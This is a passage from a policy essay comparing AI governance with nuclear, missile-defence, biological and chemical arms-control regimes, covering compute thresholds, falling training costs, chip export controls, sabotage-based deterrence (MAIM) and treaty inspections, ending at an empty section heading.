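The AI equivalent of a significant quantity would be the computing power needed to train a dangerous model. Suppose this takes 10²⁶ operations, a level that the largest training runs have probably passed, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, roughly what Nvidia's H100 manages in practice, performs about 3.1 × 10²¹ in 90 days, so finishing the run in that time would take about 32,000 chips. An inspector would have a good chance of finding such a large and expensive cluster.

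But developers keep finding better methods and data, so each year they need less computing power to reach the same level of ability. If the amount falls by two-thirds each year, a developer who needs 32,000 chips now would need only about 1,200 after three years. If plutonium worked like this, the amount needed for a bomb would fall from 8 kg to about 300 grams over the same period.

Threefold may be too low. It is close to the measurements collected in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), published in October, but other estimates are higher. One of those measurements, based on language models released up to 2023, implies a 2.7-fold fall each year. Another, based on the falling price of running models with public weights, gives 3.2-fold after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. In February, a researcher at Epoch AI gave a best guess of about tenfold a year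 for all stages of training, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. The highest estimate, 60-fold a year, comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least computing power that any model has used to reach each level on an index of ability, then averages the results using subjective weights.

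| Yearly fall in computing needed | Basis | Chips needed after 1 year | Chips needed after 3 years | Time until 1,000 chips are enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | Low end of Epoch AI's range | 16,000 | 4,000 | 5 years |
| 3-fold | Older measurements | 10,700 | 1,200 | 3 years 2 months |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI's best guess | 3,200 | 32 | 18 months |
| 60-fold | MIRI's estimate | 540 | 1 | 10 months |

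If the computing needed for such a training run fell tenfold each year, four ordinary AI servers would be enough after three years. No inspectorate could find every group of four servers in the world. The stock of chips is also growing, and computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. If needs also fell tenfold, the world's chips could support 26 times as many of these training runs after a year.

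The table may be too pessimistic, because some improvements work much better in very large training runs than in small ones. Epoch AI describes an experiment in which replacing an older type of language model with a newer one cut the computing power needed 6.3-fold at one scale and 26-fold when the researchers used 30 times as much computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) concludes that better methods may bring little benefit to someone without the computing power to exploit them. A secret project with 32 chips might therefore fall well short of what the table suggests.

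Much of the saving also seems to come from better training data, including text written by larger models. A small developer can train its model on a larger model's answers, a technique called distillation. In one early example, the smaller model kept 97% of the larger one's ability and needed only 3% of the computing power. Distillation requires access to the larger model's answers, so a company can slow the spread a little by watching for suspicious bulk use, but not if anyone can download the model.

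*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that the computing power needed for modest abilities fell by up to 8,000-fold over the years it covers, while progress at the frontier came mainly from using more computing power. A country with few chips could therefore match older models with little computing power and still remain behind the frontier. Whether keeping it behind is enough depends on the danger. A government worried about military inferiority cares about the gap between itself and its rivals. But a model that could help terrorists make a pathogen is just as dangerous after better models have appeared.

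Bomb-making has also become easier in some ways. Gas centrifuges use a small fraction of the electricity that earlier enrichment plants did, and are much easier to hide. But that change took decades, and a bomb still needs kilograms of material. Governments would need to revise a compute threshold at least every year. If they took six years, as they did to produce the Additional Protocol, the computing power needed would have fallen 729-fold, even at the slower rate of threefold a year.

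Even good accounting would become less useful over time. If a country had a million AI chips and inspectors could account for 99% of them, the other 10,000 would be less than a third of what a 10²⁶ run needs today. At the threefold rate, they would be enough for eight such runs after three years. Chips also break, so a cheater could report working ones as scrap, much as a nuclear operator might exaggerate how much plutonium it had thrown away.

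### Who controls the chips?

Very few companies can make the best chips, which gives governments a great advantage that they lack with most other things they might try to control. O'Keefe reported in 2024 that Taiwan's TSMC made 90% of advanced AI chips, and that only ASML, in the Netherlands, made the machines needed to print them. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) argues that tracking new chips from the factory would be much easier than finding those already sold. Barnett works for MIRI, but this argument does not depend on MIRI's wider views. Most AI computing power is also still in relatively few large data centres, where monitors could check how operators use it.

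The United States has used this advantage on its own, without a treaty. It began restricting sales of advanced chips to China in 2022. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration published the "AI diffusion rule", which divided the world into three groups. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains that the rule covered both advanced chips and the weights of advanced models, and barely restricted a small set of close allies. The rule resembled the NPT in some ways, but one government wrote it and the others had no say. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule, days before companies had to comply. Controls on China remained, and Washington tightened them again in November 2026.

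The episode illustrates two weaknesses that Emery-Xu and colleagues see in any non-proliferation regime. Companies in the leading countries want to sell to the customers they have to refuse, and governments tend to make exceptions for their friends. During the Cold War, a Western committee called CoCom strictly controlled exports to the Soviet bloc, but its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, is much weaker.

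Smugglers can also get round the rules, and AI Frontiers cites reports of large-scale smuggling of advanced Nvidia chips to China. The same rate of smuggling becomes more dangerous as training becomes more efficient, because it requires fewer chips. A smuggler with 1,200 chips has to hide about 150 servers, which is much easier than hiding 4,000. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommends stronger enforcement and suggests helping other countries use American AI, so that they have less reason to want powerful data centres of their own. This resembles the NPT's offer of peaceful technology, but the reasons for it are commercial and strategic.

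Chinese chipmakers are a bigger long-term problem than smugglers, because export controls give them guaranteed customers. They lack ASML's best machines, and Barnett notes that new ways of making chips have taken decades to mature. But China doesn't need the best chips to train a dangerous model. If its chips were half as fast, it would need 64,000 instead of 32,000, and better training methods would make up the difference in about eight months if they kept reducing the computation required threefold each year. Iraq used an obsolete method to enrich uranium, which suggests that a determined government may not wait for the best equipment.

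A cheater could also spread one training run across many small clusters, each below the size that inspectors watch, much as a state might divert plutonium a little at a time. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, or asking internet providers to look for unusual traffic between them. But a skilled adversary might disguise the traffic, and lower memory limits would bring many more innocent businesses under inspection.

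### After the model exists

Training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but Barnett points out that a few are enough to run it. The weights of the largest public models take up about one terabyte. Someone could copy them over a 10-gigabit connection in about 13 minutes, whereas the IAEA's shortest conversion time is a week.

Disarmament would also be harder to prove with AI. South Africa secretly built six nuclear bombs, dismantled them and joined the NPT in 1991. Inspectors then compared its production records with the remaining enriched uranium and found no sign that any was missing. A government that deleted a dangerous model could not prove that it had kept no copy. If a company had published the model's weights, anyone in the world could have a copy, and no one could prove that all of them had been deleted.

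The number of chips available would still limit what someone could do with a copied model. A few chips might let a small group get help with one attack, but running hundreds of thousands of copies to do research or replace workers takes large data centres. Export controls could therefore still affect military and economic power after failing to stop others from obtaining the model.

### Is buying time enough?

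AI Frontiers calls the nuclear regime essentially an export cartel, which works only if its members control something nobody else can get. On this view, AI has no equivalent of plutonium, because rivals can eventually make their own chips and find methods that need fewer of them. If public models are already good enough for most business and military purposes, an AI cartel has even less to withhold. AI Frontiers would rather build on bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets common standards for a technology that almost every country uses.

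Common standards would help with ordinary accidents and trade, but they offer little protection against a government or group that wants to build something dangerous. AI Frontiers also accepts that export controls give the controlling country some time before competitors catch up. That time has some value even if the controls eventually fail.

A rough calculation shows how long controls could delay a rival. Suppose they leave it with only a tenth of the chips it needs. If the number needed falls threefold each year, the rival will have enough after a little over two years. The delay is one year if the number falls tenfold each year, and less than seven months at MIRI's rate. It will be longer if small clusters benefit less from new methods. Two years could be enough to improve defences against engineered diseases or to settle how inspections should work. Seven months would help much less,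 unless governments had plans ready.

Limiting chips may also slow advances in AI methods. Researchers writing for Epoch AI found that the most important past advances needed a lot of computing power to develop and test. A country with few chips might struggle to make such discoveries but could still read about them. Most of the delay would then depend on the leading laboratories keeping their methods secret, which even the Manhattan Project failed to do.

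Barnett wants governments to prepare now, while the chips are still concentrated, so that they can restrain AI later if they decide to. Recording where chips go is easy compared with searching for them afterwards, and it doesn't commit anyone to a ban. Keeping such records seems sensible even for people who doubt that restraint will ever be necessary. The records would also help enforce existing export controls.

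Barnett concludes that to keep a compute threshold effective for more than a few months, governments would probably have to restrict research that makes training more efficient, perhaps by keeping track of leading researchers and interviewing them about their work. The NPT, by contrast, promised its members the fullest possible exchange of scientific information. Efficiency research also makes AI cheaper for hospitals and schools, so poorer countries would have good reason to object to such restrictions. Interviews would become much less useful once AI systems could do the research themselves.

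## The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and restraint based on mutual vulnerability

Export controls are meant to keep a dangerous technology away from countries that don't have it, so they don't help against a rival that already has it. By the late 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other, and both were working on missiles that could shoot down incoming missiles. In May 1972 they agreed to stop almost all of this work, deliberately leaving most of their cities undefended.

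### Why a shield looked dangerous

Suppose two countries have 1,000 missiles each, and one has a defence that can shoot down 100. If its rival fires everything, 900 missiles get through and the defence hardly matters. But if the country with the defence strikes first and destroys 92% of its rival's missiles, the rival has only 80 left to fire back, and the defence can stop them all. The defence therefore helps most if its owner attacks first. The rival can work this out, so in a crisis it has a reason to fire before it loses its missiles.

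It also has a reason to build more. Suppose it wants 100 missiles to reach their targets after a surprise attack that destroys 92% of its force. It needs 1,250 missiles if its enemy has no defence, and 2,500 if its enemy can shoot down 100. In this simplified case, 100 interceptors increase the number of missiles it needs by 1,250, and the other side will then want to match that increase.

A game-theory paper, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), gives a formula for the temptation to strike first. An attack pays only if the gain from winning is greater than

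*V*\* = (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / *π*

where *π* is the chance that the attack prevents retaliation, *D* is the damage retaliation would do, and *I* is the cost of attacking. If *D* is 1,000 and *I* is 10, an attacker with a 10% chance of escaping retaliation would need a prize worth 9,100. With a 90% chance, a prize of about 122 is enough. Missile defences raise *π*, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (ABM Treaty) was meant to keep it low.

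### What the treaty allowed

The treaty's preamble calls limits on missile defence "a substantial factor in curbing the race in strategic offensive arms" (University of Minnesota Human Rights Library). The treaty allowed each country two defended sites, one around its capital and one around a field of long-range missiles, with at most 100 launchers and 100 interceptors at each. The sites had to be at least 1,300 km apart so that they could not merge into a regional defence (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2017). The treaty banned defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. New early-warning radars had to be on the edge of a country's territory and face outwards, which made them less useful for guiding interceptors.

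Each side used its own satellites to check the other's compliance, and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide anything from them. This worked partly because big radars take years to build. In 1983 the United States spotted one under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia. The Soviet government denied for years that the radar broke the treaty, then admitted it in 1989 and took the radar down.

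A protocol signed in 1974 limited each country to one site. The Soviet Union kept its defence of Moscow. The United States chose a missile field in North Dakota and shut the site down in 1976, a few months after finishing it. The treaty had no end date, but either side could leave on six months' notice. President George W. Bush gave notice on 13 December 2001 and the United States left on 13 June 2002 (Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*). Bush said the country needed to defend itself against terrorists and "rogue states".

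The evidence that the treaty slowed the arms race is mixed. Both countries kept adding warheads in the 1970s by putting several on each missile, and both kept reducing their arsenals for years after the United States withdrew in 2002. But the political scientist James Fearon, in a chapter of the Perry World House and RAND collection, thinks this withdrawal probably contributed to Russia's development of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that no missile defence can stop. This is roughly what the theory behind the treaty predicts, though it took much longer than the theory might suggest.

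### How scientists carried the idea to Moscow

Many politicians found it perverse to object to a defence. When the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, made the case against missile defences to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at a summit in June 1967, Kosygin was furious. McNamara later recalled Kosygin telling him that defence was moral and attack immoral.

American scientists had been making the same case to Soviet colleagues for years. At the 1964 Pugwash conference in India, which brought together scientists from both blocs, Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann argued that missile defences would speed up the arms race. Their Soviet listeners were sceptical at first, but several came to agree, and some had access to the leadership. In 1967 the physicist Andrei Sakharov, who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, wrote to the leadership to support a joint halt. Formal talks began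 two years later.

In a 2019 article on the lessons of nuclear arms control for military AI, Matthijs Maas treats this as a case of an "epistemic community", a network of experts who share an understanding of a problem and whom governments recognise as qualified to advise on it. Maas argues that such a community can get arms control started if it organises. The Soviet Union also had more ordinary reasons to negotiate: its defence of Moscow was poor, and in 1969 the US Senate approved an American system by a single vote. The scientists gave both governments a common way to think about the problem, but it is hard to say how much difference that made.

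AI researchers would have a harder time playing this role. The physicists' main technical claim was that decoys cost much less than the interceptors needed to stop them, and engineers on both sides could check it. Nobody can yet check in a similar way whether superintelligence would let one country dominate the others. According to Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, influential people in China are also more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. A company that is ahead in AI also has an obvious interest in what its experts conclude.

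### No way out

The treaty rested on mutual vulnerability, meaning that each side could badly damage the other whatever the other did first. Neither government believed it could escape retaliation, so neither gave up much by promising not to try. FAS's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* says that each country left unchallenged the ability of the other's retaliatory missiles to get through. In 1983 President Reagan announced plans for a space-based shield that he hoped would end this vulnerability, but nobody could build one.

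Fearon explains why mutual vulnerability has been so durable. Before nuclear weapons, a country had to defeat an enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's cities. Nuclear weapons removed that requirement, so relative strength matters much less. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it fairly safe from invasion. Fearon compares conflicts between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk. The stronger country can lose if it cares less about what is at stake.

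### Could AI provide a way out?

A decisive advantage is a lead large and lasting enough for its holder to dominate rivals. Delaney points out that a country using one might still suffer heavy losses. It could be sure of winning a war and still lose a few cities to warheads it had failed to destroy.

AI might provide such a lead by speeding up research. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) uses the term "intelligence recursion" for AI systems that develop their successors without human researchers. Suppose two countries are six months apart and the leader's research becomes ten times faster once it is fully automated. By the time the other country automates its own research, the leader will have done five years' worth of research at the old pace. The best current evidence is the estimated 1.7-fold speed-up at Anthropic, which is well short of tenfold. China might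 also steal the leader's models, although Delaney notes that it has fewer chips to run them on. Fearon points out that even a brilliant weapon design still requires factories to build it and troops trained to use it.

A decisive advantage might also come from undermining nuclear deterrents directly. AI could help find submarines and mobile launchers, disable an enemy's command system, or run a working missile defence. A report quoted by Modern War Institute compares a country that alone has superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs, but the Aztecs had no way to strike Spain.

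Fearon doubts that AI could remove a nuclear power's ability to retaliate. A disarming strike requires thousands of steps to go right at almost the same time, and nobody can rehearse it. If it had 1,000 independent steps and each worked 99.9% of the time, the attack would succeed only 37% of the time. A worried government could also add decoys, cut its command system off from outside networks, or hide weapons in the sea or even inside the enemy's country, since smugglers already move huge volumes of drugs across borders. Fearon complains that people who dismiss these obstacles can credit AI with any ability they like. He adds that if they were right, racing to build such AI would make little sense, because nobody could safely trust their own government with that much power.

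*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) replies that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. This is true, but it does not tell us how probable the threat is. Fearon seems to have the better argument for the first few years of very capable AI, because building and testing hardware takes time. It is much harder to be confident about later years.

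Fearon's reassurance also doesn't cover the loss of great-power status. Nuclear weapons protect North Korea from invasion, but they have not made it a great power. Delaney counts China as "near-totally disempowered" if it merely loses that status. A rival's enormous economic lead could cause that loss even if China's nuclear arsenal remained intact, and a Chinese government might take great risks to prevent it. Rendall and colleagues add that even an unjustified fear of losing the deterrent could make a government quick to fire in a crisis.

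### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues expect great powers to threaten sabotage of a rival's AI project if the rival is heading for a decisive advantage. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The main target would be a state attempting an intelligence recursion. Sabotage might begin with covert interference in a training run and escalate to open cyberattacks, then missile strikes on data centres. A government that expects to lose its project this way should see little point in racing.

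| | Nuclear deterrence under the ABM Treaty | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What each side leaves exposed | Its cities | Its AI projects |
| What provokes a response | A nuclear attack | An attempt to dominate through AI |
| When the response comes | After the attack | Before the rival finishes its AI |
| What the offender loses | Its cities | Its AI project, and more if fighting spreads |
| What would undermine the threat | Missile defences | Hidden or hardened data centres |

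Hendrycks and colleagues draw a parallel with the ABM Treaty, and the last row shows why it fits. If a country protects its AI projects too well, its rival can no longer stop them with limited sabotage. They therefore recommend that governments avoid hardening AI development in ways that look like an escalation. They also recommend building data centres away from cities, telling rivals which projects would provoke an attack, and letting inspectors verify what is going on.

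The game-theory paper helps explain why a country would want to be able to threaten sabotage. In a nuclear standoff, each side is less willing to strike when the resulting disaster would be worse. In the paper's model of the race to human-level AI, the severity of a disaster doesn't affect whether countries hold back, because a country that does so is just as exposed to a disaster caused by its rival. Sabotage would give that country a way to stop its rival.

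In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) respond to critics by arguing that MAIM is about preemption and should not have to meet the standards of nuclear retaliation. They compare it instead to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They want MAIM to hold off dangerous projects for some years, until governments can agree on something more stable.

### Would the threat work?

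Before sabotaging a rival's AI project, a government has to know when to act. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold thinks the US and China are both likely to get this wrong. The US might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake it for a race to superintelligence. It might also miss a better training method that needs no new data centre, just as the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised it with the cheap and capable R1 model in January 2025.

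False alarms are a serious problem even with good intelligence. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a rival is attempting a recursion in a given year, and that analysts detect 80% of real attempts and raise a false alarm in 10% of the years without one. About 70% of their alarms will then be false, so an attack based on a single alarm would usually hit a country that was not attempting a recursion.

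Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a fully automated research programme is a useful red line, and that deterrence can tolerate some ambiguity. No country has brought down the American power grid with a cyberattack, though Washington has never said exactly how it would respond. But the loss of a power grid is obvious when it happens, whereas American laboratories have handed research to AI gradually. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, warn that a country could keep moving in such small steps that its rival never finds the right moment to object. Ambiguity makes this problem worse. Closer monitoring would help, but Arnold notes that it could double as industrial espionage.

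The targets are easy to find for now. Hendrycks and Khoja note that leading AI projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres too large and hot to bury easily, and that most laboratories have poor security. Wildeford and Delaney expect this to change if developers learn to train models across many sites or move them underground. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), warn that if projects became resistant to cyberattack and covert sabotage, the only remaining threat would be missiles. Better security, which almost everyone recommends for keeping models away from criminals, would then make any confrontation between governments more violent.

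Even a cyberattack could escalate. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 US nuclear posture review, under which the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Beijing might reasonably prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear retaliation. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, object that threatening to sabotage a rival's AI is "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a bid for total dominance is too. At present, though, bombing a data centre is an act of war, while training an AI model is normal business. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country starting a war over something that looks harmless. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba, and think a visible intelligence explosion could provoke a similar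 reaction.

Whether the plan works depends partly on how fast AI improves. According to Hendrycks and Khoja's summary, David Abecassis worries in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) that a recursion could take only days or weeks. They reply that most projections put it at months to years. Delaney thinks progress must be neither too fast nor too slow. The laggard would notice too late if it were too fast, while slow progress may never give the leader a decisive advantage, which would leave nobody with a reason to attack.

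Rehman and colleagues' best objection is that a country loses about the same by stopping its own project as by having someone destroy it, so it may as well try. In the inspection formula from the test ban talks, this is a penalty of zero. With a prize of 100 and a benefit of 2 from mutual restraint, saboteurs would have to succeed 98% of the time to deter the country. Even successful sabotage may only delay the project, since the victim can rebuild its data centres and restore its models from copies. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a determined rival might race anyway, but argue that sabotage would still slow it down, force it to spend money on protection, and show everyone what it was doing. That would be useful, but it is a much weaker result than deterrence.

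Delaney estimates a 70% chance that China would expect a sole American superintelligence to disempower it, a 60% chance that China would then use sabotage to delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three happen. The estimates are one person's guesses, and the last two are not really independent, because China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to fight. Still, a 25% chance is high enough to justify planning for this outcome, though much too low to rely on it.

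### Resilience instead of sabotage

Other researchers draw a different lesson from the Cold War. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare to counter new AI-enabled weapons, rather than try to win the AI race or slow it. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, similarly favours mutual restraint, assurance and resilience over threats of preventive war.

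This seems to contradict MAIM, which requires AI projects to stay vulnerable. But nuclear strategists wanted cities left open to attack and retaliatory missiles protected, because a country that knows its missiles will survive has less reason to fire them early. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether an AI data centre is more like a city or a retaliatory missile. If it mainly supports the economy and ordinary defence, protecting it should reduce tensions. But the same data centre might also soon be able to produce a way to disarm the other side, in which case protecting it would have the same effect as a missile shield.

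### Who would want an agreement?

The appeal of an agreement to hold back from superintelligence depends on whether a country expects to win the race. In the table's example, dominating the other side is worth 100, being dominated is worth 0, and mutual restraint is worth 60 to each side. The second-to-last column adds a 40% chance that racing causes a disaster, such as losing control of the AI, that leaves both sides with nothing.

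| Situation | Chance of winning, as each side sees it | Value of racing | Value with a 40% risk of disaster | Who prefers restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known leader | 90% and 10% | 90 and 10 | 54 and 6 | The laggard; both if disaster is likely |
| Near parity | 50% and 50% | 50 and 50 | 30 and 30 | Both |
| Unclear, both confident | 70% and 70% | 70 and 70 | 42 and 42 | Neither; both if disaster is likely |
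| Unclear, both worried | 30% and 30% | 30 and 30 | 18 and 18 | Both |

A state known to be ahead has little reason to sign. President Trump, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, has said that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and that the United States is ahead. Fear of its own technology or of sabotage could change the leader's mind. In this example, the leader prefers restraint once the risk of disaster is above one in three. If the laggard had an even chance of wrecking the project, racing would be worth only 45 to the leader, even before counting the risk of war. The threat of sabotage is the best argument for MAIM, but it works only if the leader believes it.

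Restraint most clearly suits both sides when they are near parity, which is also the situation that most resembles 1972. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. However, parity also makes cheating tempting, since a small advance can put either side ahead. Hatz describes a 2022 model by Stafford and colleagues in which closely matched competitors are especially dangerous. A defender of MAIM, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's article, says that a small gap gives neither side much reason for sabotage, but only as long as it stays small. Both sides would therefore need to be able to detect a breakout early.

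If nobody knows who is ahead, much depends on how each side rates its chances of winning. Two governments that both put their chances at 50% should want a deal, just as near equals would. Two that both expect to win will refuse one, although at least one of them must be wrong. Rendall and colleagues think this mistake is likely with AI, which is harder to count than planes or missiles and which developers still test rather badly. Two worried governments would both gain from an agreement, but would also be the most tempted to attack if the talks dragged on.

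Joint testing of each other's models by Washington and Beijing could correct misplaced confidence. It could also reveal a clear leader, which would then lose interest in restraint. The two governments would probably find it easier to sign an agreement before they knew the results.

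## The Biological Weapons Convention and the problem of dual-use technology

Six weeks before signing the ABM Treaty in May 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union joined other countries in signing the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which banned a whole class of weapons. The satellites that monitored the missile treaty were little use for checking the BWC, because biotechnology is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. A vaccine plant and a germ weapons plant can contain much the same equipment, and the BWC has no inspectors to look inside either one.

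### Banning a purpose

Members of the BWC promise never to develop, produce or stockpile germs and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. They also give up weapons and equipment designed to spread these agents in war. The convention does not list forbidden germs. A hospital laboratory may keep a dangerous bacterium to study it, but a government that grows the same bacterium for an attack violates the convention.

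This wording didn't need to change when scientists learned to transfer genes between organisms in 1973, a year after the signing, even though the discovery greatly widened what a weapons designer might attempt. A weapon made by a new method has the same illegal purpose as an old one. A rule about purposes therefore copes with fast-changing technology much better than a compute threshold does, but compliance depends on what people intend, which inspectors can't observe directly.

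The negotiators left inspections out of the convention for several reasons. Britain, which proposed the ban in 1968, thought verification was technically impossible at the time. President Nixon had already ended the American germ weapons programme in 1969, partly because his administration considered the weapons militarily useless. The United States was giving up little, so it worried less about whether others complied. The Soviet Union still opposed foreign inspectors on its territory. A member that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there.

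### The secret Soviet programme

The Soviet government greatly expanded its germ weapons programme after signing the convention. It hid much of the work in a network of supposedly civilian institutes called Biopreparat, which also did genuine medical research. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 a leak from a military site in Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. American officials suspected a weapons accident but couldn't prove it.

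Better evidence came in 1989, when a senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain. President Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992, twenty years after the Soviet Union signed the ban.

The lack of verification also hurt countries that complied. Former Soviet weapons scientists have said they assumed the United States was cheating too, and the convention gave Washington no way to show that it wasn't. A government that wrongly believes its rival is cheating may start cheating in response. An unverified ban on some kind of AI would have the same problem, perhaps to a greater degree, because outsiders would find it even harder to tell that a project had stopped.

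### The collapse of the protocol talks in 2001

BWC members began studying verification in 1991, and the Soviet revelations strengthened the case for it. Formal negotiations opened in 1995. By spring 2001 the chairman, Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had produced a draft protocol of about 200 pages. Under the draft, governments would declare their most relevant laboratories and plants, a small inspectorate would visit a random selection, and members could request investigations of suspicious sites.

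The Bush administration rejected the draft that July and said no changes would make it acceptable. American officials argued that the visits would miss a determined cheater while exposing the secrets of drug companies and American biodefence laboratories. Supporters of the protocol replied that even imperfect visits would make cheating harder and more expensive. Both arguments had some force. But the administration was also turning against other international agreements that year, including the ABM Treaty, so better-designed visits might not have saved the protocol.

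The BWC still has no verification system. In December 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told a working group on strengthening the convention that it also lacks a permanent body to assess new science (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026). He warned that AI is making it easier to obtain the means to develop biological weapons. In September 2025, President Trump had proposed an AI verification system to help enforce the convention. AI could search trade records and scientific papers for suspicious patterns, but someone would still have to visit the laboratory and judge what the work was for.

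### Adding inspectors to a ban on purposes

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), which took effect in 1997, also defines what it bans by purpose, but it has an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The treaty lists the most worrying chemicals in three schedules. Schedule 1 covers those with little or no peaceful use, as WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025) explains, while the other two include chemicals that industry uses more widely. Governments declare the plants that handle listed chemicals above certain amounts, and inspectors visit some of them. Members have budgeted for 241 industry inspections in 2027, according to the UK government's *Statement to the 30th session of the Conference of States Parties*.

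Inspectors had verified the destruction of all declared chemical weapons stockpiles by July 2023. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, calls the Chemical Weapons Convention one of the most successful disarmament treaties but acknowledges serious violations.

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) combines a ban on purposes with lists of chemicals, and this has worked fairly well. In 2018 attackers in the English city of Salisbury used a nerve agent from a family that was not on the lists. The attack was already illegal because of its purpose, but CWC members did not agree to add these chemicals until late 2019. An AI agreement could likewise combine a broad ban on certain purposes with a list of measurable activities that companies must report, so that the ban would still apply while officials updated the list.

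### Challenge inspections remain unused

A CWC member that suspects another of cheating can demand a challenge inspection almost anywhere on the other's territory at short notice. The accused country can't refuse, although it may shield secrets unrelated to the accusation. Blocking the inspection takes a three-quarters vote of the OPCW's Executive Council.

No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention had ever requested a challenge inspection by July 2025, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). Members have preferred special missions and technical visits, including in Syria and Ukraine. In March 2026, France and other members took a milder step under the article that allows challenge inspections and jointly requested clarification (OPCW, *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524*, 2026).

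Governments have good reasons to hesitate before demanding an inspection. They may have to reveal how they learned of the suspected site, they will look foolish if the inspectors find nothing, and the accused may demand an inspection in return. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested one after a 2018 chemical attack in Douma, Syria, instead of launching air strikes. That would at least have tested the procedure in a case where the accusers had already made their suspicions public.

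The threat of a challenge inspection may still deter some cheating, but a threat that nobody has carried out since 1997 probably becomes less convincing each year. Practical preparations are also incomplete, as 51 members had not told the OPCW by May 2025 where its inspectors should enter the country. An AI agreement might work better if some data centres were chosen for inspection at random, so that no government had to accuse another first.

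### What inspectors learned in Syria and Ukraine

Syria joined the CWC in 2013 and declared a stockpile, and the OPCW soon verified that this stockpile had been destroyed. But President Assad kept using chemical weapons during the civil war, as *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz 2026) recounts. For years inspectors reported that Syria's declaration was inaccurate and incomplete, but they couldn't establish what was missing.

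Inspectors learned much more after Assad fell in December 2024. By November 2025 they had visited 19 sites and had enough information to conclude that Syria should have declared at least two locations, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session* (2025). UN News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reports that in May 2026 they found undeclared munitions, including rockets of a type used in a notorious 2013 attack.

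Verification therefore worked better in Syria than in the Soviet case, because other governments had an official warning that something was wrong. But it didn't stop the attacks, and the full truth didn't come out until the government changed.

The war in Ukraine has exposed a different weakness. The CWC allows police to use tear gas but forbids armies to use it as a method of warfare. Laboratories working for the OPCW found CS tear gas in samples that Ukraine had collected near the front line. Members must declare the riot control chemicals they hold, but they don't have to accept regular inspections of them. Even if inspectors counted every canister, they couldn't tell whether a police officer or a soldier would use it. Similarly, inspecting an AI model may not reveal who will use it or why.

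Inspections also need steady funding. In November 2026 the OPCW was missing a quarter of its annual budget of €83 million, largely because the United States had not paid its full contribution. Deutsch (2026), in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, reports that the OPCW planned to pause operational activities in December and might have to suspend the destruction of munitions in Syria. An AI inspectorate that depended on one or two rich countries for money could face a similar shortfall, especially if those were also the countries it inspected most.

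### Vaynman and Volpe's two variables

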